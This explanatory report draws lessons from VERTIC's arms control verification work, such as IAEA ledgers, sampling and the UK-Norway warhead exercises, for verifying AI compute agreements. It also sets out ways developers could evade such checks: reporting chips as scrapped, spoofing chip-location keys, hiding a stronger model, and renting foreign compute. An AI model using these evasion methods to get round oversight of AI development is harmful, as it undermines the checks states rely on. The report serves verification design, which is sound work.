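# Lessons from VERTIC's arms control verification experience for verifying international AI agreements

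## What is VERTIC, and what has it said about AI?

VERTIC, the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre, is a London charity that studies how states verify international agreements, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether other states are keeping them. It dates from 1986 and works mainly on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments and researchers now also discuss agreements on artificial intelligence, such as a limit on the size of the systems that anyone may train. Such a limit would be of little use if nobody could tell who was breaking it. Arms controllers have worked on that problem for decades, and VERTIC has followed their work for most of that time, so its record is a reasonable place to look for lessons that might apply to AI.

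VERTIC works through research, training, assistance and sharing information, according to its directory profile from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, *Verification Research, Training and Information Centre*. It is not an inspectorate and has no powers under any treaty, so it cannot demand entry to laboratories. Its bulletin, *Trust & Verify*, began in June 1989. VERTIC's *Thirty years of Trust & Verify* (2019) describes how much there was to report in the decade that followed: a chemical weapons ban, a nuclear test ban, and stronger checks on civilian nuclear material.

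Foundations and governments fund VERTIC. In its July 2025 bulletin, executive director Larry MacFaul thanks Ploughshares and Rockefeller for supporting its work on biological weapons, along with the European Union and seven governments, including Canada, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its budget is small. NGO Explorer's *The Verification Research Training and Information Centre (Vertic)* lists its latest annual income as £1,726,539, in figures dated October 2024, and the July 2025 bulletin lists fourteen staff. Governments that fund VERTIC's projects are also parties to the treaties it comments on, so what it studies depends partly on what they want studied.

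Most of VERTIC's work falls under two headings. One is verification and monitoring, which covers what to look for and how to look for it. Norway funds three VERTIC hubs in Africa, Central Asia and Latin America that help states without nuclear weapons build expertise in verifying nuclear disarmament. VERTIC also took part in the UK-Norway Initiative on verifying that warheads have been dismantled. Its staff help the United Nations prepare to investigate alleged biological attacks. The UN has no standing body for these investigations and relies on a roster of experts, so in 2019 VERTIC ran a tabletop exercise on how a team of these experts would work alongside the local police and health authorities already responding.

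VERTIC's national implementation work helps states turn treaties into domestic law. VERTIC took up this work partly because talks to add a verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) had failed. The BWC, the 1975 treaty that bans germ weapons, still has no such system. VERTIC reported on the talks through the 1990s, and MacFaul writes that they "imploded". In 2003 VERTIC produced the first study of how states had put the convention into their own law, and found significant gaps. Its lawyers have since supported more than 150 states, using model laws among other tools. A smaller compliance programme deals mostly with UN sanctions on North Korean shipping.

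### The vocabulary of verification

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has 193 parties, illustrates how verification usually works. A state first makes a declaration, a formal statement of what it holds or does. Under the CWC, this covers any chemical weapons and the industrial plants that handle certain chemicals. Others then want to know whether the entries are true (correctness) and whether anything is missing (completeness). Completeness is much harder to establish because inspectors have to search for undeclared plants, rather than visit ones they already know about.

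An on-site inspection is a visit to a place that the agreement covers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) makes routine visits to declared sites, and any party may request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects. The negotiated rules for a visit are called managed access. They let a company cover equipment or log off computers to protect its secrets, as long as inspectors still see enough to reach a finding.

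National implementation measures are the laws, regulations and authorities through which a state carries out a treaty at home. *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues, 2025), a statement by VERTIC and a partner organisation to the treaty's members, points to Article VII, which obliges every party to adopt such measures. This matters because a treaty binds only states, so each state needs domestic law to regulate its chemical plants. Science and technology (S&T) review is the regular examination of whether new discoveries affect a treaty. The BWC is also weak in this area, with no review mechanism apart from conferences every five years, as Jean Pascal Zanders, an independent chemical and biological weapons specialist, notes in VERTIC's July 2025 bulletin.

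For AI, the nearest thing to a declarable material is compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run a system. People count it in chips or in arithmetic operations, and one count leads to the other:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of time in use × seconds

Software is easy to copy and hide, whereas large collections of chips need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. This is one reason for the interest in basing AI agreements on compute. Another is that an inspector who knew which chips a site had and the dates they ran could put an upper bound on the training done there, without reading any code. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and busy 40 per cent of the time, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. A quarter as many chips would need 400 days.

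Counting chips does not show what they are for, and early efforts at chemical disarmament faced the same difficulty. Zanders recounts how committees of the League of Nations, preparing for the disarmament conference of 1932–1934, tried to define a chemical weapon. They rejected a list of agents because scientific advances would make it outdated, and they also rejected definitions based on toxicity or chemical structure. They settled on a definition based on purpose, which forbids the use of a toxic agent as a weapon but not the agent itself. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion, and it is central to both the BWC and the CWC.

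A compute ceiling closely resembles the technical definitions that those committees rejected, and it would become outdated in a similar way as developers learned to get more from each operation. The CWC defines its ban by purpose, but it also has schedules of chemicals that help inspectors decide which plants to focus on. An AI agreement might best use compute in the same way, to identify which sites need watching rather than to define dangerous AI.

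### AI as a tool and AI as the thing limited

"AI verification" can mean using AI to help check an agreement about something else, such as biological weapons or sanctions. It can also mean checking an agreement that limits AI itself, which requires evidence about chips, data centres or training runs. Success at one is little evidence of success at the other. For example, a program that spots a suspicious laboratory in satellite images does not help inspectors establish what a data centre has computed.

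The most prominent official proposal so far would use AI as a verification tool. In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), based on an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He gave no technical design in the speech.

It also left open what the system would check against. MacFaul, writing two months earlier, observed that BWC parties have no agreed set of measures for monitoring compliance and no body comparable to the OPCW. Although AI can sort evidence faster than analysts can, it cannot give anyone the right to collect that evidence or settle how much of it amounts to a violation. States have been stuck on both points for decades and are still negotiating. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification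 among the seven topics for the group of states charged with strengthening the convention. The group held its penultimate session in August 2026 and is due to report to a review conference in 2027, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's commentary *Risky Business*.

### VERTIC's record on new technology

VERTIC has followed emerging technology for years, usually by asking how it affects an existing treaty. The issue of *Trust & Verify* that opened with Chalmers's *Diplomatic momentum and the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (2024) also included a survey of additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) and an article on the lessons for national law from the conviction of a man in Britain for building a drone to carry chemical weapons.

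VERTIC's most developed technical project is a model of North Korea's nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of plants that runs from uranium mine to weapons-grade material. Inspectors have had no access to these plants for many years. VERTIC's *North Korea's Weapons of Mass Destruction Capabilities* describes how the work is divided. Researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California use open sources to identify each facility and what it does. VERTIC enters their findings into simulation software from the UK's National Nuclear Laboratory to estimate how much fissile material the country has made. The Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, then uses the results to work out which facilities verifiers should prioritise.

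The model's inputs are uncertain. According to *North Korean Fissile Material*, an abstract that appears to describe the same model, the modellers therefore enter probability distributions instead of single figures, and the output is a range. The abstract notes that the full extent of production is unknown outside intelligence agencies, especially for highly enriched uranium. North Korea also keeps adding facilities. *Modeling Plutonium Production in the Experimental Light Water Reactor of North Korea* (Gustavsson, Andersson and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include VERTIC's Grant Christopher and Hailey Wingo, examines a reactor that started up in October 2023 and could make plutonium for warheads as well as, or instead of, electricity.

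None of this depends on AI, but it may be the part of VERTIC's technical work that transfers most directly to agreements about AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model estimates a state's plutonium at between 40 and 60 kilograms and the state declares 25. Inspectors would know to ask about the gap first, though it would not prove cheating, since the model may be wrong. The estimate would also give them some evidence about whether the declaration is complete, which they cannot establish by visiting declared sites alone. An outside estimate of how many AI chips a country has bought or made could be used in the same way to check a declaration of compute.

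VERTIC has looked directly at AI as a tool for monitoring ships. The Winter 2025 issue of its bulletin carried an article on using AI to track "dark ships", vessels that switch off the transponders that broadcast their position. Software usually picks out ships in satellite images and matches them to the broadcasts. Ships that match no broadcast deserve a closer look.

Evaders can also corrupt the records that such matching relies on. Roel Walravens, a VERTIC researcher, described in the July 2025 bulletin how swindlers set up convincing ship registries in the name of states that had never authorised them. One, which claimed to act for Micronesia, "registered" 103 ineligible vessels and collected $600,000 in fees. For a time the International Maritime Organization's website listed it as a genuine provider. A system that checked ships against that listing would have accepted the fake registrations,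 however good its image recognition.

VERTIC's work with King's College London on monitoring the BWC comes closest to designing a verification system around new technology. As MacFaul describes it, the researchers write hypothetical scenarios in which someone produces a biological weapon, then search each one for "observables", signs of the necessary capabilities that monitors could look for. They use these to compare options for monitoring compliance. An observable might be an order for fermentation equipment or a high-security laboratory with no obvious civilian customer. Either could have an innocent explanation, so monitors would presumably need several signs that together make sense only as part of a weapons programme. In September 2025 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published an account of the project, "How new technology could make it easier to identify covert bioweapons programs".

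The approach also applies outside biology. For AI, an analyst could start with a government that plans to secretly train a forbidden system, list what it would have to buy, build and hire, and ask which of those steps an outsider could see.

In September 2024, the same collaboration had published a *Bulletin* article on the opposite worry, that AI would help people make biological weapons. Its text is almost certainly the one in UNDEF's *El desinterés y la exageración confunden los riesgos reales*, a repost by Argentina's defence university that names no authors. The article, which acknowledges sponsorship from a US State Department fund for verification, criticises hype about this risk. It describes an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students asked chatbots how to obtain a dangerous virus and within an hour had four candidate pathogens and advice on ordering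 DNA. But it argues that information was never the main obstacle. Living organisms change and behave unpredictably, so a weapon-maker faces long trial and error, and skill in handling pathogens is a higher barrier than obtaining them.

Parts of the article are out of date. It cites a British intelligence assessment from July 2023 that likened AI to an extremely junior analyst, a description that no longer fits the models of late 2026. The argument about laboratory skill holds up better because it rests on the history of weapons programmes rather than the limits of one generation of chatbots. Still, better models may lower the skill barrier too, by coaching people through their mistakes.

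The article ultimately called for a structured assessment of AI's effect on biological weapons, by individual states, outside experts or a scientific advisory body within the BWC. VERTIC's lawyers have continued to pursue the idea. In March 2025 two of them attended a University of Sussex workshop on a "structured inquiry tool" for the overlap between AI and chemical and biological weapons, and MacFaul promises tools to help states deal with fast-moving technology when they draft laws.

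In all of this, AI is either a tool for monitors or a possible aid to weapon-makers. Neither MacFaul's history nor the programme news in the July 2025 bulletin contains a proposal for verifying limits on AI itself, so any lesson for such limits has to come from comparison. Verifying disarmament and verifying limits on AI do require at least some of the same skills. In the same issue, Noel Stott, a senior researcher at VERTIC, quotes a 2021 British working paper on the expertise that future disarmament verification will need. Alongside explosive detection and materials science, the paper lists computer science, tamper-indicating materials, software authentication and information theory, which would also be useful for inspecting data centres.

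## Can declarations and inspections account for the world's AI chips?

An agreement that limits compute needs a record of who holds the chips. The best-tested approach is the ledger that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states are not diverting uranium and plutonium to weapons. A similar ledger would work well for chips, in some ways better than it does for plutonium. But it would cover only the chips that someone has entered in it, and as training becomes more efficient, a smaller number of missing chips is enough to matter.

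### The nuclear ledger

The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets out the procedure. Each nuclear plant forms one or more "material balance areas", zones in which staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. The operator starts with the opening stock, adds receipts and production, and subtracts shipments and losses. The result is the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. The operator then takes a physical inventory, normally once a year, and compares the two:

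material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

The state reports these figures to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's own records, recalculate the book inventory, and visit around the time of the physical inventory to measure a sample of items. The IAEA also matches the sender's record of each shipment to the receiver's. If the sender recorded 100 kilograms and the receiver measured 95, someone has to explain the difference. Finally, analysts judge whether measurement error could account for any remaining differences.

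At plants that handle powders and liquids, some difference between recorded and measured stock is normal. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent when a plutonium reprocessing plant compares the two, and it treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough that a bomb can't be ruled out. At a plant that handles 800 kilograms a year, ordinary measurement error could therefore hide the theft of 8 kilograms. Chips don't have this problem because they are separate objects with serial numbers. Under the IAEA's glossary, the difference for countable items such as sealed fuel assemblies should be zero, and inspectors should investigate any discrepancy.

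### The same ledger for chips

A chip ledger would treat the factory, the server assembler, the distributor, the data centre, the repair depot and the scrapyard as separate areas, with an entry at both ends of every transfer. Here is a year at one data centre, with invented numbers:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20,000 |
| Received | +5,000 |
| Shipped to other sites | −1,200 |
| Scrapped | −300 |
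| Book inventory | 23,500 |
| Physical count | 23,440 |
| Unaccounted for | 60 |

Suppose the operator shows that 45 of the 60 are at a repair depot, whose own ledger lists the same serial numbers, and that a clerk entered another ten twice on arrival. Five are still missing. Five chips are too few to train a large model, but losing five a year at each of hundreds of sites would add up, so inspectors would need to track the total over time as well as each year's figure.

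A chip ledger is weakest where chips enter it and where they leave it. Full nuclear safeguards procedures begin only once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, and a chip agreement would also have to choose a starting point. If it started with finished servers, a factory could record good chips as defective and sell them off the books. Starting earlier would mean putting inspectors in the factory. An owner could similarly divert chips by reporting them as scrapped, and the IAEA lists overstated discards among the known ways to conceal a diversion. IAEA safeguards on waste end only when the nuclear material in it can't practicably be recovered. For chips, inspectors could watch the shredding or check the serial numbers of what goes into the shredder.

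Chips sold before the agreement would also be hard to account for, because no inspector saw them leave the factory. Huawei alone had sold about 1.5 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of March 2026, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI cited in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Owners would have to declare their existing chips, and inspectors would have to check those declarations against old sales records.

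*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools and considers a "hardware inventory report" for data centres. It rates the report's feasibility as low because no central body has the power to demand such reports, not because the hardware would be hard to count.

### Counting chips, or having them report where they are

Counting chips needs little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. The host must let the inspectors in and show them its inventory. The manufacturer must provide serial numbers and sales records, and help prevent smuggling between the factory and the site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of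 verification methods, rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

The alternative is a chip that reports its own location. Servers in known places send the chip a message, and it signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A cheat can only add delay, which makes the chip appear farther from a server than it is, not nearer. Several servers can narrow the location to a region.

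This requires much less of the host, which has to keep its chips connected and let others know roughly where they are. The manufacturer has to do more, because it must build the function and a well-protected key into new chips or supply a second processor to sit beside old ones. If someone extracts the key, a cheap computer in the declared building can respond in place of a chip on another continent. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) therefore expects that inspectors would still have to visit to confirm that such mechanisms are present and intact.

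Experts disagree about how soon any of this could be ready. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, reports that some experts think verification hardware would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. Those estimates also cover devices more ambitious than location reporting, which is probably one of the easier kinds. Even so, an agreement signed soon would have to begin with people counting chips and add location reports as new hardware replaced old.

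Neither declarations nor inspections show who is using a chip. The board warns that developers can rent computing capacity in another country, on chips that would still be where their owner declared them. One possible remedy it describes is for developers to notify a government or international body before a large training run, and for the company renting out the chips to confirm that they have done so before granting access.

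### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors could learn a good deal from a small sample. Suppose 1 per cent of the chips on a declaration are missing. If inspectors pick n serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that they find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^n

With 298 checks, this is about 95 per cent. The size of the declaration hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 298 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000.

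To find out whether declared chips are missing, inspectors must pick chips from the declaration and look for them in the racks. Picking chips from the racks and checking them against the declaration can reveal undeclared chips, but not missing ones.

Operators could try to hide missing chips from inspectors who check only a sample. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing nuclear material from another plant for the length of an inspection and putting dummies in place of missing items. Serial numbers that are hard to alter and visits to several sites on the same day would make borrowing difficult. To catch dummies, inspectors could switch a chip on and have it run a test calculation.

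A clean sample is also less reassuring than it sounds. One per cent of Huawei's 1.5 million chips is 15,000, which is a lot of computing power to lose track of. The IAEA avoids this trap by starting from the quantity that would matter, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, instead of a percentage. Its formula is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D is the number that would have to be missing to make up that quantity, and β is the risk of overlooking the gap that inspectors are willing to accept. To have a 95 per cent chance of noticing 5,000 chips missing from 1.5 million, inspectors would need about 900 checks. That is still a manageable number.

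### Chips that nobody declares

Sampling a declaration tests whether it is correct, but not whether it is complete, so it cannot find a data centre that a state left out. Baker recounts how the IAEA's earlier nuclear safeguards, designed around declared plants, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check completeness as well, which led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Baker finds no known major failure under this stronger system. That is encouraging, but there have been few known attempts to cheat it, and a successful one would have gone undetected.

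The best evidence that chip declarations are complete may come from trade and factory records. Inspectors could add up every chip that factories have made, subtract those scrapped, and compare the result with the total that all parties declare. This is feasible because few companies make advanced chips. The UN board says that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of them. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers will increasingly be able to spread one training run over many sites.

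The global total would show that chips were missing but not where they had gone. It would also be wrong if a state with its own chip industry hid part of a factory's output. Inspectors would need other evidence in those cases, including power data and satellite images. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests that power use, heat and network traffic can give some clues about what a data centre is doing.

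Epoch AI's study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of how much outsiders can learn without access. Cottier and Bye used high-resolution satellite images to identify the cooling units on and around the buildings, and from these estimated that four buildings could run 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They excluded another group of nearly identical buildings because it had far fewer cooling towers. Water vapour above one tower and the blur of turning fans suggested that parts of the site were running.

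Satellites could not show which chips were inside the buildings, so the researchers inferred this from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming a four-month gap between sale and use. Their estimate for the three buildings already operating was equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Like VERTIC's model of North Korean plutonium, the estimate is useful mainly for deciding what to ask. If the true figure were 81,000 and Huawei declared 45,000, the declaration would fall within the range despite omitting computing power equivalent to 36,000 H100s.

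Horinger is also a large site that Huawei has publicised. Finding unknown sites across a whole country is much harder. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own survey of more than 1,000 facilities puts the total at over 24 gigawatts, and Horinger's four buildings would be about 1 per cent of that.

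People who work at a hidden site may be the best source of information about it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims, including claims about chip production. A data centre stays secret only if everyone who builds, supplies and runs it keeps quiet, but whistleblowers would be hardest to protect in the countries best able to keep people quiet.

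Some of this work could start before any agreement exists. Krawec gives the highest feasibility rating to a public database of news, company announcements, patents and chip shipments, modelled on one that the IAEA updates twice a day. Researchers could build it without permission from any state or company. It would be incomplete, but inspectors could later use it to cross-check declarations, as the IAEA does with its own database.

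### How many missing chips would matter?

The answer depends on how much compute it takes to train a dangerous system, and that amount is falling. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of verification and enforcement methods, defines a compute threshold as the quantity above which a violation becomes possible. Take a threshold of 10^26 operations, the level at which a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in practice, then a run of 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) needs

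10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

That is fewer than the 36,000 chips that could go missing within the uncertainty at Horinger. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that continues, the same capability will need about 4,800 chips after one year and 800 after two. The last column below applies the IAEA's formula to a declared stock of 1.5 million chips.

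| | Operations needed | Chips for 100 days | Checks for a 95% chance of noticing that many missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 10^26 | 29,000 | about 155 |
| One year later | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | about 940 |
| Two years later | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | about 5,600 |

A training threshold of 10^26 operations may already be too high. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder and chief architect Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. An agreement that capped training at 10^26 operations would have allowed those models.

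*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that the largest Claude models may well have used more, and that the damage depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. This is a fair point, but a higher compute requirement would only delay the problem. If a capability needs ten times the threshold today, sixfold yearly gains would bring it under the threshold in about 15 months (log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.3 years).

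Continuing to lower the threshold could work for some time for declared chips, since 5,600 spot checks a year would not overwhelm an inspectorate. Undeclared chips are the harder problem. The Horinger figures imply roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, so 29,000 chips would draw nearly 60 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling, while 800 would draw less than 2 megawatts and could fit in an unremarkable warehouse. A secret project might not have the best algorithms, which would slow the decline in the number of chips it needs but not stop it.

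A lower threshold would also cover many more owners, including universities and ordinary companies. Inspectors might eventually have to deal with consumer graphics chips, which *How to Catch a GPU* leaves out of its analysis. Baker's estimate that inspections would cost no more than nuclear ones assumes that the rules cover only compute-intensive work in data centres and that ordinary chips can't be used to evade them. Those assumptions become less safe as the threshold falls.

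Negotiators could instead combine a compute threshold with a limit on what models can do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Better algorithms would not weaken such a limit as they would a compute threshold, because it would apply however little compute a model needed to reach it. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make large gains through reinforcement learning. To measure a model's loss, inspectors would also have to know that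 the model existed and have its owner's permission to test it.

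## How can inspectors check a data centre without learning its secrets?

Inspectors can count every chip in a data centre without learning what the chips are computing. To find out, they would have to examine the models, training data and code, the things AI companies and governments most want to keep secret. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files has the model.

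Inspectors can sometimes avoid this conflict by staying outside. The LessWrong post *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile. But a banned AI model fits on a hard drive and looks like any other file. Nuclear warheads are a closer comparison, because inspectors would have to confirm what an object is without learning how it works. VERTIC helped start the first project in which a nuclear-armed state and a state without nuclear weapons worked together on that problem.

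### The UK-Norway Initiative

In late 2006 VERTIC, the UK Ministry of Defence and Norway's radiation protection authority began to arrange a technical exchange. From 2007 four Norwegian laboratories worked with the ministry and the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which runs Britain's warhead sites. They wanted to know whether Norwegian inspectors could confirm that Britain had dismantled a warhead without learning how to build one. Protecting that knowledge was a legal matter as well as a security one, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway build a warhead and forbids Norway to receive such help.

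VERTIC was the independent observer of the UK–Norway Initiative. The Initiative's *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (2009) describes VERTIC's job as giving non-technical advice, looking for examples in other treaties, explaining the results to the public and judging whether the project was meeting its own goals. VERTIC's role shrank after 2010, according to *The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019), a study of British verification research.

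To reduce the risk of leaks, the two countries swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power with ten "Odin" bombs left. Britain played "Luvania", a state without nuclear weapons that Torland had invited to verify the dismantling of one bomb. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. After a rehearsal in November 2008, the inspectors visited in December to see the site and negotiate what they could do there. They returned in June 2009 for the dismantling, which took several days.

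Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) records the limits on the inspectors. The hosts took their phones and watches, escorted them everywhere and covered sensitive equipment with shrouds. Inspectors wrote on numbered notepads, which the hosts read before releasing. They could use their own computers in an office outside the secure area, but inside that area the hosts supplied all the equipment and took the measurements while inspectors watched. A few inspectors saw the bomb's outer casing, but none saw its core, only sealed containers that the hosts said held it.

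The inspectors therefore concentrated on the chain of custody, meaning proof that nobody had swapped or opened the container along the way. They swept the rooms for radiation and sealed them. They marked each seal with glitter glue, which sets in a random pattern that is very hard to copy, and later compared photographs of the patterns. By the end they were highly confident that the declared object had gone through the declared process.

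Some seals also peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts' staff, so some inspectors had the chance to take measurements unsupervised. The hosts also realised that individually harmless answers could together reveal a secret, so a host might do better to agree to requests only "in principle" until it had seen them all.

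In December 2010 the two sides ran a shorter exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, this time in their real roles. The planners told the British hosts to put security first and to react to requests rather than volunteer information. *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative* reports that the hosts refused to provide maps, allow satellite positioning, discuss transport or explain how the weapon's container was built. They let in four inspectors at a time, for 75 minutes. The teams had not agreed what "the facility" meant, so the inspectors expected 75 minutes in the storage room, but the hosts included the time spent changing into protective clothing.

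The inspectors completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results, although both exercises used the same treaty documents. Much of the difference between the exercises came from the hosts' attitude. Some came from vague wording, which VERTIC's observations in the 2009 slides had warned about: "Unclear language leads to uncertainty, no exceptions." An AI agreement would have the same trouble with a phrase such as "training run" unless it specified whether that includes failed attempts and later fine-tuning. Plant reports that the visit did at least convince Norwegian participants that Britain's security concerns were genuine.

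### The information barrier

The project's main invention was a box that measured the radiation from a sealed container and showed only a coloured light. A detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays, and software compared them with those of the declared material. A green light meant a match, and a red light meant the material was absent or there was too little of it. The box then deleted the measurements.

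The hosts needed to know that the box didn't store or transmit its measurements, which in a real inspection could reveal the warhead's design, and the inspectors needed to know that the hosts hadn't rigged it to show green for anything. The two countries therefore designed it together and kept it simple, with ordinary commercial parts that either side could examine. Inspectors could ask the hosts to swap a part and then take the old one apart. They couldn't take apart a used data-processing module because it might still hold secrets, even though a cheating host would most want to tamper with that part.

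Random selection helps inspectors detect tampering in equipment the host supplies. Suppose a host offers ten identical units and has rigged one of them. The inspectors pick one at random to use and dismantle the other nine. If dismantling always reveals tampering, they will miss the rigged unit one time in ten. If the host rigs two or more, they will find at least one. The teams tried random selection on seals in 2010, and it worked until both sides lost sight of the chosen seals on the way to the container.

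According to Plant, building equipment that both sides could trust was harder than detecting nuclear material. The project ended in 2016, when the researchers published the full design online as a research tool. They said it was not ready for real inspections.

### Is it a real warhead?

A green light in the exercise meant that the container held the declared material, but not that the material came from an Odin bomb. A host could keep its bombs and let inspectors watch it dismantle a fake with some plutonium inside. A perfect chain of custody would only prove that nobody had swapped the fake for something else along the way. Specialists call this the initialisation problem, and Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledged that none of their measures solved it.

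Persbo and Bjørningstad (2008), from VERTIC and Norway's radiation authority, had argued before the exercises that complete proof was impossible. It would require inspectors to open the weapon and compare it with a guide to its design, which no state would allow. Any agreement would have to accept some uncertainty.

Russia, the United States and the IAEA had already worked around the problem in the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for it, explains in the same article that they chose to check whether a container held more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium, not whether the plutonium came from a warhead. They aimed to keep it under permanent monitoring and out of military use, whatever it had been before. An AI agreement could similarly account for all the computing at a site instead of trying to prove which model is the dangerous one.

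### From warheads to models

At a data centre, the initialisation problem is that a developer could hand over a harmless model for testing and keep a more powerful one hidden. But unlike warhead inspectors, data centre inspectors can repeat some of the training. Training is a long calculation, so a second run with the same starting point, code and data should produce nearly the same result. If it does, that is good evidence that the declared model came from the declared run.

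*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task into four questions: whether the declared computing happened as described, whether it obeyed the rules, whether known data centres did any other computing, and whether there are hidden data centres. Tracking chips helps answer the last question, but the other three require evidence about what the chips did.

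The proposed equivalent of the information barrier is a "trusted cluster", a small data centre where the developer brings its secret files to be checked. The inspecting side supplies and operates the chips, so it knows they aren't rigged. The developer's side controls the room around the chips and checks everything that leaves. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together.

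Software could do most of the checking inside a data centre. An article in Lawfare notes that both sides can read a program in full beforehand and design it to delete the data it examines, which nobody can do with a human inspector's memory. It describes a demonstration in which OpenMined, a nonprofit, worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic to run jointly inspected code on data that each organisation kept private. Checking months of training would rely on the same principle but be a much larger job.

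### One inspection, step by step

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement caps training runs at 10^26 operations and requires each new model to pass a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. A developer declares a data centre with 20,000 chips. It says 16,000 of them spent 90 days training one model. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, that comes to about 5 × 10^25 operations.

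During the run, the developer saves a snapshot of the model every ten minutes, 12,960 in all, which takes a lot of storage. The developer sends the inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each snapshot, and of the code and data. A fingerprint is a short string that doesn't reveal a file's contents but stops matching the file if anyone alters it. Like the glitter on the seals, it lets inspectors detect a later substitution. It also commits the developer to one account of the run before the developer knows which parts the inspectors will check.

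When inspectors visit, the hosts cover screens and keep code, model weights and customers' data out of sight. The inspectors examine a sample of the chips and check that nobody has tampered with the seals on the power meters.

They then pick 60 of the ten-minute segments at random. The developer takes the snapshots, code and data for those segments to the trusted cluster, which confirms that they match the fingerprints and repeats the calculations. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the segments, or about four and a half days of the run, the chance that all 60 would look clean is

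0.95^60 ≈ 0.05

Repeating the 60 segments would take 500 similar chips about two weeks. The cluster also runs the biological weapons test on the finished model.

Finally, the inspectors check whether the site did anything else, using a ledger of chip-hours:

| Declared use over 90 days | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Training the model | 34.6 |
| Answering users' requests | 6.9 |
| Idle or under repair | 1.7 |
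| Total for 20,000 chips | 43.2 |

If the power meters show that the supposedly idle chips were busy half the time, those chips could have performed 1.2 × 10^24 operations, only about 1 per cent of the cap. But if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, that is nearly half the computation needed in two years to match what a run at the cap achieves today.

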